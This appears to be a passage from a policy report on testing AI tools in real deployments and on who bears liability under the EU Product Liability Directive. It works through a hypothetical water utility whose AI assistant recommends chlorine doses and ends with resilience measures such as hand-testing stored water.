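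The researchers measured what the radiologists and the software achieved together in ordinary clinics, then waited to see which women developed cancer. The result therefore includes the effect of any tendency to trust the software too much, which a test of the software alone would have missed. The figures are specific to Swedish screening, so a hospital with less experienced radiologists might get a different result.

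The developer's own test results can be badly wrong. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

The integrator could run a modest trial across its customers, which would be too large for a small utility to run alone. For three months, half of the plants would use the assistant while the others chose doses as before, and laboratories would measure the chlorine at the tap in both groups. With 100 plants in each group and one sample a day from each plant, the trial would produce about 18,000 measurements. The main obstacle would be keeping the model unchanged throughout, which needs the developer's agreement.

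### Who pays when the assessment is wrong

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it explicitly counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers. The directive applies to products placed on the EU market or put into service after December 8, 2026.

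Suppose the water utility is in the EU, and a family falls ill because the assistant recommended too little chlorine. The family could sue the integrator, as the maker of the product, and the developer, as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, the family can recover the full amount from either, and neither can use a contract to escape its liability to the family. If the technology makes a defect too hard to prove, the family only has to show that one is likely. The court must then presume the defect, though the companies can try to disprove it. The utility may also be liable, since the directive covers movable goods, which arguably include tap water.

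The developer has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the integrator's product. For example, it might argue that the integrator should have converted the sensor's units, and the integrator could reply that a sound model would have detected the unconverted units. Both companies therefore have a reason to write down their assumptions before the sale.

The directive does much less for infrastructure operators and businesses. Only natural persons can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. The utility couldn't recover the cost of a ruined pump under the directive, and a bakery that closed for lack of clean water couldn't recover its lost sales, though both might have claims under other laws. In finance, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the client, and the directive covers harm to people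 but not lost money. The directive would therefore not cover much of the cost of a blackout or a payments failure.

EU politicians disagree about whether AI needs liability rules beyond the AI Act. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted new rules, with one comparing AI to a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full set of rules. But the Act mainly covers what companies must do before any harm occurs, and it doesn't compensate the people or businesses harmed.

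*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains how these gaps weaken prevention. If several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that exempts one of them encourages that party to do too little to prevent it. At present, the person who approves the last step may be liable while the designer of the part that caused the error is not. At the water utility, the approver would be whoever was on shift. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes making developers and deployers jointly responsible for correcting unlawful results, and barring developers from passing that duty downstream by contract. If a deployer adapts an open model, the proposal would hold the deployer liable first.

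*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) identifies the US case *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a test of whether laws written for people can deal with breaches by AI models and agents. But even a broad ruling would be a weak incentive for a small utility that couldn't pay for a major outbreak. A utility that would go bankrupt after losing $2 million has little more reason to guard against a $50 million loss than a $2 million one. This is another argument for inspections before anything goes wrong.

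### Resilience to errors that nobody predicted

Companies will miss some risks however well they divide the work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad set of defences, of which making models behave as intended is only one. They call resilience the most neglected of these and want it to become central, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society can't rely only on controlling them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a similar case for adapting society as well as restricting what models can do.

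The water utility could build resilience by holding a day's treated water in a tank and testing it by hand before it reaches the town. Staff could then catch a wrong dose whether it came from the model, a blocked pump or a tired colleague. If the tank and test stopped nine in ten of the errors that now get through, the expected loss would fall from $200,000 a year to $20,000, even if nobody discovered the problem with the old sensor.

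Kapoor and colleagues were announcing a research organisation, not reporting results, so they don't estimate what resilience costs or say who should pay for it. Testing the water's chlorine level by hand would also be of little use if staff asked the same assistant what the level should be.
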